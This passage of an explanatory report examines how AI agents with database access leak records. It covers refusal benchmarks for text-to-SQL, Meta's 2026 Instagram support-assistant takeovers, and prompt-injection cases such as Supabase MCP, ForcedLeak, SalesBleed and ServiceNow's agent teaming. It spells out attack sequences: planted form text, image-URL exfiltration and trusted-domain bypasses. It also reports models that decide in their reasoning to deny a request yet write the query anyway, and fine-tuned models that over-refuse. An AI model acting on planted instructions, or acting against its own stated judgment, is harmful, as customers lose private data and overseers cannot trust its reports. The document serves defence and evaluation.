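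| Query tried to read a real, forbidden column | 69 | 144 |
| Violating query returned the reference answer | 43 | 30 |

The last row overlaps with the other two. A likely reason for the increase is that a full schema shows the model both that a diagnosis column exists and that the receptionist can't use it. When the column is hidden, the model can't fully answer the question and has no clear sign that the answer is off limits, so it often uses the columns it can see instead.

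More surprisingly, GPT-5-mini's attempts to query forbidden columns doubled when the column names were hidden. Names such as "email" are easy to guess, and the model may have been trained on BIRD's schemas, which are public. But most of the extra violations were wrong answers, and fewer violations returned the reference answer. Hiding columns therefore made GPT-5-mini less useful without clearly making it leak more. It did make the coder version of DeepSeek V3.2 safer, cutting the number of violating queries that returned the reference answer from 329 to 54.

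### When the reasoning and the output disagree

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the two don't always match. Fei and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Snowflake-R1-7b to mark certain audits as overdue. The model's reasoning correctly established that this meant changing records, which the user's role didn't allow. Instead of refusing, the model wrote a query that read the audit records. Fei and colleagues say that the model often correctly decided to deny a request in its reasoning but produced a query anyway, though they give no count.

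*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) reports a plainer version of the same fault. Mistral-7B, another small model, sometimes began its answer with "Access Denied" and then wrote some or all of the query. This can leak records if the software around the model searches the output for SQL and runs whatever it finds, but not if the software stops at the refusal.

Reasoning still helps on average. When Klisura and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, the scores of their two best designs on Spider fell by 0.08 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 also did better than the other version, although the two may differ in more than reasoning.

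### A second model as verifier, and fine-tuning

A company that doesn't trust one prompt commonly either has another model check each query before it runs or trains the model on examples of correct refusals. Klisura and colleagues compared both methods against using a single prompt. They gave each of 233 databases from Spider and BIRD four roles, from unrestricted access down to a few harmless tables, and wrote the permissions as the GRANT statements that a real database uses.

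Their main score is F1 on refusals. Precision P is the share of refusals that were correct, recall R is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). A score of 1 means no mistakes in either direction. The table gives the scores without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Spider: one prompt | Spider: verifier | Spider: fine-tuned | BIRD: one prompt | BIRD: verifier | BIRD: fine-tuned |
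|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | – | 0.701 | 0.852 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 0.832 | 0.883 | – | 0.757 | 0.851 | – |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.878 | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.646 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.663 |

The verifier improved every score, bringing all four models to between 0.87 and 0.89 on Spider. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier in each case, so the scores with the verifier mostly measure how well GPT-4o-mini checks a query. When Mistral-7B checked GPT-4o-mini's queries instead, the score on Spider dropped from 0.877 to 0.671.

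Long policies weakened the verifier too. On BIRD, its F1 score fell from 0.904 with policies averaging 2,700 characters to 0.690 with those averaging 22,700. For the long policies, Klisura and colleagues report a recall of 0.974 but also say that the system wrongly permitted 33% of queries. A system that refuses 97% of forbidden requests can't also wrongly permit a third of queries. The two figures would be consistent if the recall were for permits instead of refusals. Until that is settled, the F1 scores are safer for comparing designs than for estimating how much would leak.

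Fine-tuning did best on Spider, where the training examples came from, but carried over poorly to BIRD. Fei and colleagues found part of the reason when they trained Llama3-SQLCoder-8b on Spider. The model refused more often but got little better at distinguishing forbidden questions from permitted ones. It correctly refused 91% of forbidden questions on Spider, up from almost none, but it also began to refuse permitted questions, in 20% of all cases. Its safe execution accuracy fell from 61% to 45% on Spider and from 38% to 17% on BIRD.

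Putting worked examples in the prompt takes fewer resources than training, but neither group found that it reliably helped. In Klisura and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the examples lowered the score for all four models. On LiveSQLBench, Fei and colleagues saw one model improve by about four points and another get worse by nearly six.

### Rules about how a column may be used

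Real permissions often depend on what a query does with a column, as well as which columns it reads. Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026) tested such rules in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*. A column could be public, hidden, usable only in query conditions, or usable only inside a count, sum or average. For example, an analyst might be allowed to see the average salary but not any individual's salary.

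A query counted as a leak only if it used a column in a way the policy prohibited, so poor answers from permitted columns were excluded. Even by that narrower measure, Claude Opus 4.5 leaked on 20.4% of the Spider questions and 17.8% of the BIRD questions when the prompt was its only safeguard. The smaller, cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked on 22.8% and 16.0%. Opus wrote many more usable queries than Haiku but was hardly any safer.

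These rules are probably harder to follow than most rules a company would write. Miyamoto and colleagues assigned them by formula, based on column names and how often the reference queries used each column, and they describe the main setting as the worst case for a model. They also checked each query on its own. The average salary of a group with one member is that person's salary, and none of the text-to-SQL tests here cover leaks by this kind of deduction.

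Ordinary software prevented leaks much better than the prompt did. When a program checked each query, reported any problems to Claude Opus 4.5 and let it try again up to three times, leaks fell to 0.5% on Spider and 5.0% on BIRD. A working system could presumably block most of the remaining leaks too, because the program could flag them. Asking a model to verify its own queries was less effective. Three open models that did so still leaked on 1.4% to 27.0% of the Spider questions.

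Miyamoto and colleagues reduced leaks to zero on all three open models with a program that changes how the models generate text. A language model picks each token from candidates with different probabilities. The program follows the query as the model writes it, and wherever a column name comes next, it removes every column the policy prohibits in that position. The model therefore can't write a forbidden query, however likely that query would otherwise have been. If no permitted column is left, the program turns the output into a refusal.

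The guarantee covers only basic SQL, and the method didn't work with the Claude models because it needs access to the model's token probabilities. The method also doesn't ensure that answers are correct. Using it, the largest open model correctly answered 48% of the permitted Spider questions and 18% of the permitted BIRD questions.

### Agents that answer customers

Refusal is also a problem for agents that reply in prose. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested agents on invented customer records in a real product from Salesforce, their employer. Besides setting ordinary tasks, they asked for information the agents should have withheld, such as other customers' email addresses and orders, internal sales figures and unpublished pricing rules. GPT-4o judged whether each reply refused the request or showed awareness that the information was confidential.

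With the standard prompt, nine models refused between 0% and 2.1% of these requests in a single exchange. That prompt didn't include the confidentiality guidelines, so the result mainly shows that agents don't supply such a rule themselves. Huang and colleagues also ran the models with the guidelines added, which is a better test of whether agents follow one. GPT-4o-mini had the highest refusal rate at 62.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1 each refused 24.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick refused only 1.7%. In longer conversations, most models refused less often.

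Some agents that didn't refuse may still have leaked nothing, because they failed to find the confidential data. The agents were bad at finding things, and none completed more than 39% of the customer-facing tasks in a single exchange. Huang and colleagues also say the added guidelines reduced task performance. Completion fell from 38.8% to 33.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for most of the other models the change in a single exchange was less than one percentage point.

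Models can also be too restrictive when the rules cover workplaces in general instead of databases. Klisura and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on OrgAccess, a 2025 collection of invented workplace requests that the model has to grant in full, grant in part or reject. With a single prompt, the average F1 over the three decisions was 0.29 on the easy requests and 0.20 on the hard ones. On the medium and hard requests, the model never correctly granted full access. A verification step raised the averages to 0.38 and 0.25.

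All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well refuse more reliably, since GPT-5 did much better than the small models. But the test with Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that more capable models may not improve on every type of rule.

### Would the database block the query anyway?

A database administrator could object that this matters little because a well-run database checks permissions itself. If the receptionist requests diagnoses, the database returns an error or blanks out the values, whatever query the model writes.

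Fei and colleagues largely accept this, saying that enforcement should stay in the database and that their benchmark measures the step before enforcement. Blocking a query is safe, but it leaves the user without an answer and doesn't show whether the model should have refused earlier or could have answered with permitted columns. On this view, a violation is mostly a failure of usefulness. Some of these failures are worse than an error message, because a user who asks for diabetic patients and gets a list of everyone may not notice.

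The objection is right if each query runs under the asker's own database role. If the receptionist's queries run under hers, GPT-5 can fail to refuse 16% of the forbidden questions on BIRD without releasing any forbidden values. But if her role restricts her to the right columns and still covers every patient's row, the database will return file 4,813.

The objection fails for an agent that uses a broad service account, as the clinic's assistant does, because the database treats every request from that account as authorised. The permissions in the prompt are then the only ones that depend on who is asking, and only the model applies them. Likewise, in Baig and colleagues' hotel experiment, only a refusal by the model could have kept the agent out of the second hotel's records.

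If the agent uses a service account, the tests give a rough idea of how often it would leak records. On BIRD, where about 1,000 of the 1,534 questions should have been refused, GPT-5-mini tried to read a forbidden column in 69 cases. That is at most 7 attempts for every 100 forbidden questions, and the database would have run all of them. Real staff probably ask far fewer forbidden questions than the benchmark contains, which would lower the total number of leaks.

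A determined asker would raise the 7% failure rate. The text-to-SQL questions were ordinary requests from the original collections, so none was written to talk the model out of its policy, and a refused user had no chance to rephrase. If each rewording had an independent 7% chance of success, an asker who tried ten would get through about half the time. The tries are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that refuses one version of a question will tend to refuse similar ones.

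## What happens when an outsider simply asks?

In the spring of 2026, outsiders took over Instagram accounts by asking an AI support assistant for password resets. Meta, which owns Instagram, had built the assistant for people locked out of their own accounts. The outsiders could talk to the assistant directly, so they didn't have to plant text in a record like whoever wrote the clinic's referral letter did.

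### The Instagram account takeovers

When Meta (2026) launched the assistant in March, the company promised that it would help with account problems from start to finish and typically reply in under five seconds. On Facebook, the assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings. Meta had also begun using it to help people who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with select cases in the US and Canada.

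Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to state attorneys general, describes the fault. A locked-out user could ask for a password reset link by email. The system failed to check that the email address was the one registered to the account, so it sent the link to any address the requester gave. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

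The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists a breach that began on 17 April, was discovered on 31 May and affected 20,225 people, including 30 in Maine. The total covers users without 2FA whose passwords were reset through the tool and whose accounts an intruder probably entered. It is an upper bound because, as Meta notes, some of the logins may have come from the rightful owners. The newsletter this week in security wrongly reported it as a minimum in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*.

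The accounts held email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, private messages and activity histories. Meta told the attorneys general that it didn't know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed. A week later, Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) told users that the intruders may also have reached connected Facebook and Threads accounts.

The assistant helped a stranger log in to someone else's account, and Instagram then showed the stranger the private messages as it would have shown them to the owner. The data was exposed through an account takeover rather than a database query. The check Quarkslab added to its medical assistant can't help after a takeover, because the intruder is logged in as the victim.

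Meta wrote that it turned the assistant off on the day it identified the attacks, and that it cancelled the outstanding reset links from the faulty path. It made affected users pass a security check and told them to choose new passwords. It also planned to add the missing address check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems across its platforms. When the attacks stopped is less certain. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* cites TechCrunch reports that more users were losing accounts on 2 June, the day after Meta's spokesman said the company had fixed the problem.

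### Confused deputy, prompt injection or ordinary bug?

Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) called the assistant a confused deputy because it apparently had permission to change accounts but no way to verify who was asking. Experts interviewed for Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* called the attack prompt injection. In its letter, Meta instead said that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path", which had failed to match the email addresses.

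Meta's explanation and the confused-deputy one largely describe the same fault. The outsider had no right to receive a reset link for someone else's account, but Meta's system had the power to send one and did so when asked. That meets the formal condition for a confused deputy, whichever component should have made the missing check. Hardy's compiler also worked as its programmers intended. The two explanations differ over whether the deputy was the assistant or the recovery software behind it. Meta has a commercial reason to avoid blaming the assistant, but it planned to repair the address check, which fits its version.

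Prompt injection is a weaker explanation for these cases. In the published reports, outsiders asked for a service the tool existed to provide and lied about whose account it was. It isn't clear that they needed to override any of the developer's instructions, and Willison doubted for a similar reason that "prompt injection" was the right label. A model that ignored every injected instruction could still have passed on a well-formed request containing the wrong address.

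Meta's letter does not explain why the assistant could start a reset through a path without the check. If people could reach the same path through an ordinary web form, the flaw did not depend on the language model. If only the assistant could use it, Meta had given the model a way around a safeguard that applied elsewhere. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* favours the second reading and places the missing safeguard in the path the AI could call. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift similarly told Reuters that Meta had given the model privileged actions without matching access controls. Meta has published too little about its system to settle the question.

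In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that there were many others and nobody could block them as a class. He concluded that chatbots were not trustworthy enough for this job. He is right about attempts to persuade a model, because nobody can list every persuasive wording. But wording can't affect the address check if software refuses to send a link to an unregistered address.

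But some locked-out people have also lost access to their old email account, and that rule keeps them out unless Meta accepts another kind of proof. If a language model then has to judge the proof, Schneier's objection applies again.

Two-factor authentication was also a check the assistant couldn't waive, and it seems to have stopped the attack. The security journalist Krebs (2026) reported that the hackers who publicised the method said the method failed on accounts with a second factor. The Decoder reported that attackers bypassed the second factor entirely, but that conflicts with both the hackers' statement and Meta's letter.

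### Why "only the logged-in patient" is not a permission check

Quarkslab ran its demonstration on a small application built for the purpose, not on a real clinic's system. The plain request for another patient's history succeeded at first. The testers then told the model that it could access records only for the logged-in patient, and it refused the same request.

Next, still logged in as the same patient, they sent the assistant a web page containing a hidden request for the other patient's history, and the assistant returned it. Finally, they repaired the tool so that it compared the requested number with the one in the user's session, and removed the extra instruction from the prompt. This time the hidden request failed.

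| The tool | Instruction in the prompt | What the patient sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | A plain request | Other patient's history |
| No check | Only the logged-in patient | A plain request | Refusal |
| No check | Only the logged-in patient | A file with a hidden note | Other patient's history |
| Compares with the session | None | A file with a hidden note | Refusal |

Quarkslab reported one outcome for each combination, so the table gives no failure rates. A newer model might well refuse in the third row too, but for a different reason. The repaired tool rejects every mismatch, whereas the instruction only makes the model less likely to call the tool for someone else's file, and other text in the context can make that call likely again.

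The instruction, as published, also omits the logged-in patient's number. Unless that number appears elsewhere in the context, the model has nothing to check a request against and must rely on the asker's own claim about who they are.

### Other agents that deal with the public

Microsoft promoted a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how the security company Zenity built and attacked a simplified replica of that agent. The replica read a support inbox that anyone could write to, looked up customer details and forwarded requests to the right employee.

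An outsider sent the agent an email worded as a correction to its instructions, and the agent replied with a file of about 10 rows showing which employees handled which accounts. In response to a second email, it sent dozens of customer records from a connected Salesforce database. No employee had to open or approve anything. Sharbat doesn't say whether the records were invented, but they came from Zenity's replica, so the test is not evidence that McKinsey's customers lost any data.

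These emails were prompt injection, and the injection was direct because the agent was dealing with their author. The model chose both which records to fetch and which address to send them to. Zenity reported the flaw in February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix in April and paid Zenity $8,000. Judging by Zenity's tests, the fix was mainly a classifier that detects injected instructions, and Sharbat expects other wordings to get past it. He advises builders to list the addresses that may trigger an agent. Such a list keeps strangers out but doesn't stop one listed customer from obtaining another's records.

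Telephone agents face the same problem, and their callers usually have to prove who they are during the conversation. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulated call centres for a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics company, and compared two ways of connecting seven models to the customer database. In one, the agent could read raw records, including the details it used to verify callers. In the other, it queried the database through an intermediate layer and saw only aggregated results. Another language model played the attacker, making ten attempts in each of five roles, such as an impatient customer or a supposed insider.

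When agents had access to raw records, attackers got past the identity check in 9% to 18% of attempts, depending on the model, and obtained private data in 14% to 28%. With query access, both rates were zero for every model, probably because the agents couldn't see the records themselves. Attempts to gain extra privileges still succeeded in 3% to 15% of cases, so limiting the data didn't make the agents hard to persuade.

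The exact figures need some caution. One published rate, 10.4%, is impossible with fifty attempts unless Li and colleagues averaged over repeated runs. GPT-4o judged the outcomes, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Human attackers got past the identity check more often than automated ones did. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a fall to zero in all seven models. All five measures concern attacks, so they don't show how well either design served genuine callers.

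An agent can also disclose something useful while refusing a request. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) placed 3,300 simulated calls to 11 voice agents working for a fictional bank. The agents were supposed to reveal nothing on file until a caller correctly gave the last four digits of a card, a name, and either an address or a phone number.

| What the caller did | Calls the agents handled correctly, out of 33 |
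|---|---|
| Invoked a branch manager to skip verification | 33 |
| Applied pressure as a bank employee | 32 |
| Claimed to have passed verification earlier | 29 |
| Probed for which detail was wrong | 13 |
| Probed for a name or address | 11 |
| Failed verification repeatedly | 11 |

An impostor can guess the right details much faster if the agent tells him which ones are wrong. Suppose he has the card digits, ten possible names and ten possible addresses. If the agent says only that the details don't match, he could need 100 tries to find the right pair. If it says which detail is wrong, he needs at most ten, because each try tests a name and an address separately.

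Meyer and colleagues all work for the company that runs the simulation platform. A single language model graded the calls, with no human-graded calls to check it against. Modest grading errors could not explain the gap between the first three rows and the last three, but each row describes only one scenario.

### Comparison with a human call-centre worker

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs that callers can also talk human support staff into giving them access to someone else's account. Meta had a problem with account takeovers before it had the assistant. *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better* (Dissent, 2024) reported on a letter in which the attorneys general complained of a dramatic rise in takeovers on Facebook and Instagram.

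Human workers and AI agents pose almost the same authorization problem. A worker who can open any customer's account has authority the caller lacks, and a convincing lie can lead the worker to use it. The same remedy works for both. For example, software can block reset links to unregistered addresses whether a person or a model requests them.

The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing an Instagram account. Company rules may require that, but Goldin says staff don't always manage it. Neither Meyer and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested human staff with the same calls, so their results can't show whether people or AI agents are easier to fool.

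Assistants differ more clearly from human workers in speed and scale. A deceived worker handles one caller at a time, and the next caller may reach somebody more suspicious. An assistant can talk to many people at once, and anyone who learns of a fault in it can exploit the fault immediately. The 20,225 possible takeovers over the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May average about 460 a day, or one every three minutes. The real pace was probably uneven, since Krebs reports that word of the method began to spread on several Telegram channels on 31 May. Software can also work through a long list of customer numbers without the fatigue or suspicion that might stop a worker.

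The missing address check was a fault in ordinary code, so the same request could work repeatedly on accounts without 2FA. A model's refusals are less predictable, as the 13 successes in 33 calls suggest, and a caller who fails can call back. An agent that keeps no record of earlier calls will treat him as a new customer. However, Meta could withdraw its assistant everywhere in a day, much faster than a company can retrain thousands of employees.

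Withdrawing an assistant also takes help away from its legitimate users. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credits AI with making recovery faster and simpler, and reports a relative increase of more than 30% that year in the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada. Human staff could take over when an assistant fails, but only if customers can reach them. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, people who had lost their accounts said they had no way to take the problem to a human.

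## How can text planted in a record make an agent disclose other records?

Companies let strangers write into their databases through contact forms, support tickets and email, and employees then ask an agent to read the submissions. Any of that text can make the agent disclose other records in the same way as the clinic's referral letter. Security companies have made agents leak records this way in tests of products from Supabase, Salesforce and ServiceNow.

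### From a public form to a leak

The published cases follow much the same sequence:

1. An outsider fills in a form or opens a ticket and includes instructions for an agent.
2. The company's software stores the text as an ordinary record.
3. Hours or weeks later, an employee asks the agent about that record.
4. The text enters the model's context next to the employee's request, and the model acts on both.
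5. The agent reads other records, using either its service account or the employee's permissions.
6. The agent puts what it read where the outsider can see it, such as in a reply on the ticket.

Most steps in this attack are normal operations, since the form is meant to accept text from strangers and the tools run the calls they receive. Sean Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, notes that a firewall has nothing to detect at the first step because the ticket contains plain sentences and no malformed data. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park calls the later steps "return-to-tool", meaning that planted text makes the agent use its approved tools against the person it works for.

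The outsider can't choose when an employee will ask about the record, but he can wait, because the text stays in the database and each question about the record is another chance for it to work.

In 2023, before most of these products existed, Pedro, Castro and colleagues showed in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* that text one user had stored in a database could change what a web application did for another user. The applications they studied used a language model to write SQL.

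### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Simon Willison named the conditions for such a leak the "lethal trifecta". The agent has access to private data, it reads text that may contain an attacker's instructions, and it has a way to send data back to the attacker (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). The leak needs all three conditions, so a company can prevent it by removing any one of them, even if the model follows every planted instruction.

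Each removal also costs something, as the clinic's assistant shows:

| Element | At the clinic | A change that removes it | What the doctor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Other patients' files | Open no files in a session that reads an outside letter | Comparing the letter with the patient's file |
| Untrusted text | The referral letter | Keep outsiders' text away from the agent | Summaries of letters |
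| A way out | Email and other outgoing messages | Take away every tool that sends anything outside | Sending replies through the assistant |

The trifecta describes only disclosure. In one of Park's scenarios, a support ticket leads an agent to encrypt every customer's email address in a database, and only the attacker has the key. This attack doesn't require any data to leave the system, so blocking outbound data wouldn't prevent it.

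### Three accounts in one Supabase database

Supabase hosts databases for software developers, and publishes an MCP server through which coding agents can query them. The AI security company General Analysis built a support system on Supabase to test that connection, and Willison wrote about the result in July 2025. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out the three database roles involved. (Pomerium sells software that controls agents' access to such servers.)

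| Role | Who used it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| anon | A customer using the public form | Create their own ticket and messages |
| support | A human support worker | Read and answer tickets, but not open sensitive tables |
| service_role | A developer's coding agent | Run any SQL on any table |

The developer asked the agent, running in the code editor Cursor, to show the latest ticket. The customer's message in that ticket contained instructions, which the agent followed. It read a private table of integration tokens, credentials for logging in to other services, and wrote the table's contents into the ticket as a new message. The customer refreshed the page and saw the tokens.

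The database's row-level security rules worked for the customer and the support worker. They had no effect on the agent because it used service_role, which Supabase exempts from them by design. That role is for trusted programs that have to see everything, and Supabase's documentation warns developers never to expose its key to customers. The agent didn't reveal the key, but a customer's words influenced what the agent did with it.

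Under the narrower support role, the database would have rejected the query for tokens, but the agent could still have read other customers' tickets and copied them into the attacker's ticket.

The attacker used the ticket both to plant the instructions and to receive the leaked records. Willison notes that most attacks of this kind depend on a user connecting several MCP servers, such as one with private data and another that can send messages. Supabase's server alone provided access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out.

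The server also had a read-only mode, which Supabase's documentation now recommends by default. In this mode, the server runs queries as a database user without write permission and turns off its other tools for making changes. This blocks the method General Analysis used to extract the tokens, because an agent that can't write to the database can't post them in the ticket. The agent can still read the tokens, however, and a coding agent often has other tools, such as one that opens web pages, any of which could leak them.

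Read-only mode can also fail if the software enforcing it is flawed. Park describes a packaged MCP server for Postgres, the database system Supabase uses, that was advertised as read-only but had a flaw that let a query get around the restriction. The flaw had been public for more than a year, yet the package still contained the faulty code. Trend Micro reported this in January 2026 to Docker, which distributed the package, and the package disappeared from Docker's site soon afterwards. It had more than 100,000 downloads, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the count is a poor guide to how many companies were exposed.

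### Supabase's answer

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, published in September 2025, disputes two impressions left by the demonstration. It reports that no Supabase customer had suffered a data leak through MCP, and it says that MCP did not bypass row-level security, which stayed fully in force. It adds that an MCP server may run at a higher privilege, and that this one had. The two sides therefore agree that the rules were intact and that the agent used an account to which they didn't apply.

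Supabase first tried to fix the problem by wrapping query results in warnings against following commands in the results. It tested these warnings on weaker models that fall for injections more easily, and also experimented with classifiers. Both measures act on the untrusted text without removing it, and Supabase said they reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

Its main advice was to keep agents away from production data (the live records of real customers) and connect them only to test databases or anonymised copies. This removes private data from the trifecta. It suits a coding agent well, because a programmer can usually test a ticket page on invented tickets, but it can't work for an agent whose job is to answer real customers, or for the clinic's assistant.

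Even among programmers, the advice may not reach those who most need it. Supabase observes that many newcomers who build software with AI work directly on their production database, with no separate copy for testing and no security team to stop them.

Supabase also restates Willison's three elements in what it calls technical terms: a model that can interpret instructions, tools the model can call by itself, and access to private data. That list omits the text written by outsiders and the means of sending data out. Almost any useful database agent meets all three conditions, so the list gives a developer little help in finding what to change other than access to the data.

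### ForcedLeak and SalesBleed

Many companies keep their customer records in software from Salesforce. Salesforce also sells Agentforce, a platform for building agents, and offers Web-to-Lead, a form that companies put on their public websites. Anyone who fills in the form becomes a "lead", a possible customer with a record in the company's database. Two security companies, a year apart, used the form to make Agentforce disclose records.

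Noma Security published the first case, ForcedLeak, on 25 September 2025. An employee asked Agentforce about a lead, and text in that lead's record led the agent to collect data from other records. In the example Willison discusses in *ForcedLeak*, the data were the email addresses of the company's leads. The agent then added an image to its answer and put the email addresses in the image's URL. A browser has to send a request to an image's URL to display it, so the request carried the data to the attacker's server without the employee having to click anything.

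Salesforce guarded against this with a list of domains from which the browser was allowed to load content. Zenity explains that one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it while Salesforce still trusted it. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, and Salesforce began enforcing a feature called Trusted URLs for Agentforce on 8 September. Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, that its patches kept the agents' output from going to untrusted addresses.

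A year later, on 24 September 2026, Zenity published SalesBleed, an attack that used the same form and got past the Trusted URLs control. This time the agent could read accounts (the records of existing business customers) as well as leads, and the demonstration took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Zenity's view that the instructions could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach.

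The filter behind Trusted URLs misread some web addresses and let them through. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) describes two ways this flaw let data out. In the first, the employee's browser sent the data out by loading an image, as in ForcedLeak. The second used Slack, a workplace messaging service that fetches a preview of any link posted in it, so the data left as soon as the link appeared. Agentforce could tell the employee that it had blocked the content when the request had already gone out.

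| | ForcedLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Web-to-Lead form | Web-to-Lead form |
| Data in the demonstration | Leads' email addresses | Company names, deal sizes, email addresses |
| Outbound control that failed | A list of trusted domains, one of which had expired | A filter that misread some addresses |
| Reported to Salesforce | 28 July 2025 | 1 June 2026 |
| Fix for the way out | 8 September 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
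| Published | 25 September 2025 | 24 September 2026 |

Poireault dates the last fix to 18 August, while Antipov and 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, say that Zenity confirmed it on 19 August. Both are probably right, since Zenity could only confirm the fix once it was in place. Based on these dates, Salesforce took 42 days to close the exfiltration route in ForcedLeak and 78 days in SalesBleed.

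Another part of SalesBleed took longer to fix. The agent could post in Slack conversations without asking the employee or showing who had prompted the message, so an outsider could send phishing messages under the name of the company's agent. Zenity confirmed the last repair on 21 September, and the agent now asks the employee before it takes risky actions in Slack.

The sources also disagree about whose permissions the agent used. Antipov writes that the agent could reach whatever the employee was allowed to see, while 三村 emphasises permissions granted to the agent itself. If Antipov is right, a check of the employee's permissions would have approved every record, as it did for the hotel manager's agent. If the agent's permissions were wider than the employee's, the same check would have stopped some of the theft.

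### Why the same attack came back

Both of Salesforce's repairs limited how data could leave. They left the other two elements, untrusted text and access to customer records, in place because companies put the form on their websites to hear from strangers and bought the agent to work with those records. 三村 describes Trusted URLs as one layer of defence that was never meant to prevent prompt injection. An attacker who finds another way to get data out can therefore still use the form to give the agent instructions.

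Other researchers have also planted instructions through forms. In August 2025, a month before ForcedLeak became public, Zenity showed that attackers could use customer complaint forms to plant instructions in Salesforce records, although its demonstration changed or corrupted records rather than sending them out. In April 2026, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), Capsule Security found that text submitted through public forms could make agents on Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio disclose company data. Salesforce and Microsoft issued patches.

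The image technique predates Agentforce. Zenity traces it to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it against Microsoft's Bing assistant. In June 2025, Aim Labs published EchoLeak, in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out data in the address of an image. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new ways emails could make Copilot leak data without a click.

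EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and SalesBleed each bypassed a control meant to restrict where data could go. EchoLeak sent its request through a genuine Microsoft domain that was on the trusted list. ForcedLeak used a trusted domain that had changed owners. SalesBleed worked because the software misidentified which domain an address belonged to. A list of trusted addresses can work only if somebody keeps it current, no domain on it forwards data elsewhere, and the checking software parses addresses exactly as browsers do.

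Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, concludes that vendors can't completely patch these risks and that companies need a separate layer of security around their agents. The history supports the first claim better than the second. A vendor could also stop an agent's answers from loading any outside images or link previews. Employees would lose some logos and charts, but there would be no list for an attacker to get around.

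### When one agent enlists another

Splitting work among several agents doesn't break up the trifecta if an agent that can only read tickets can ask another agent to change them. AppOmni, which sells security for business software, found this problem in Now Assist, the AI system of the workplace-software company ServiceNow (The Hacker News, November 2025).

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories. The other could read, create and update records in a large group of tables. Costello also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read other people's.

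In one test, an ordinary user opened a ticket containing planted instructions. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, the system looked for a second agent that could carry out the planted instructions and found the one that updates records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's own ticket, where that user could read them. In other tests, planted text led an agent to give a user the administrator's role or to send records out by email.

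ServiceNow's access rules were working throughout. They stopped the ordinary user from opening the confidential ticket directly but let the agents open it, because Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. No account was exempt from the rules the way service_role was at Supabase, so this case is closer to the doctor and the referral letter. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was also switched on, but it didn't prevent the attack.

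Several settings made the attack possible. By default, agents published to the same chat channel joined the same team, and agents on a team could find each other. The tools also had to run without a person approving each action. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation instead of the product.

ServiceNow is right that customers may want agents to find other agents and that administrators can limit this. But AppOmni reports that administrators often don't realise their agents have been grouped. Those administrators are unlikely to look for a setting that limits it.

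AppOmni recommends that a person supervise any tool that changes records or sends email, and that companies put agents with different jobs on different teams. With separate teams, an agent that reads tickets could still follow planted text, but no other agent on its team could write the stolen contents into another ticket.

### Images and similar questions

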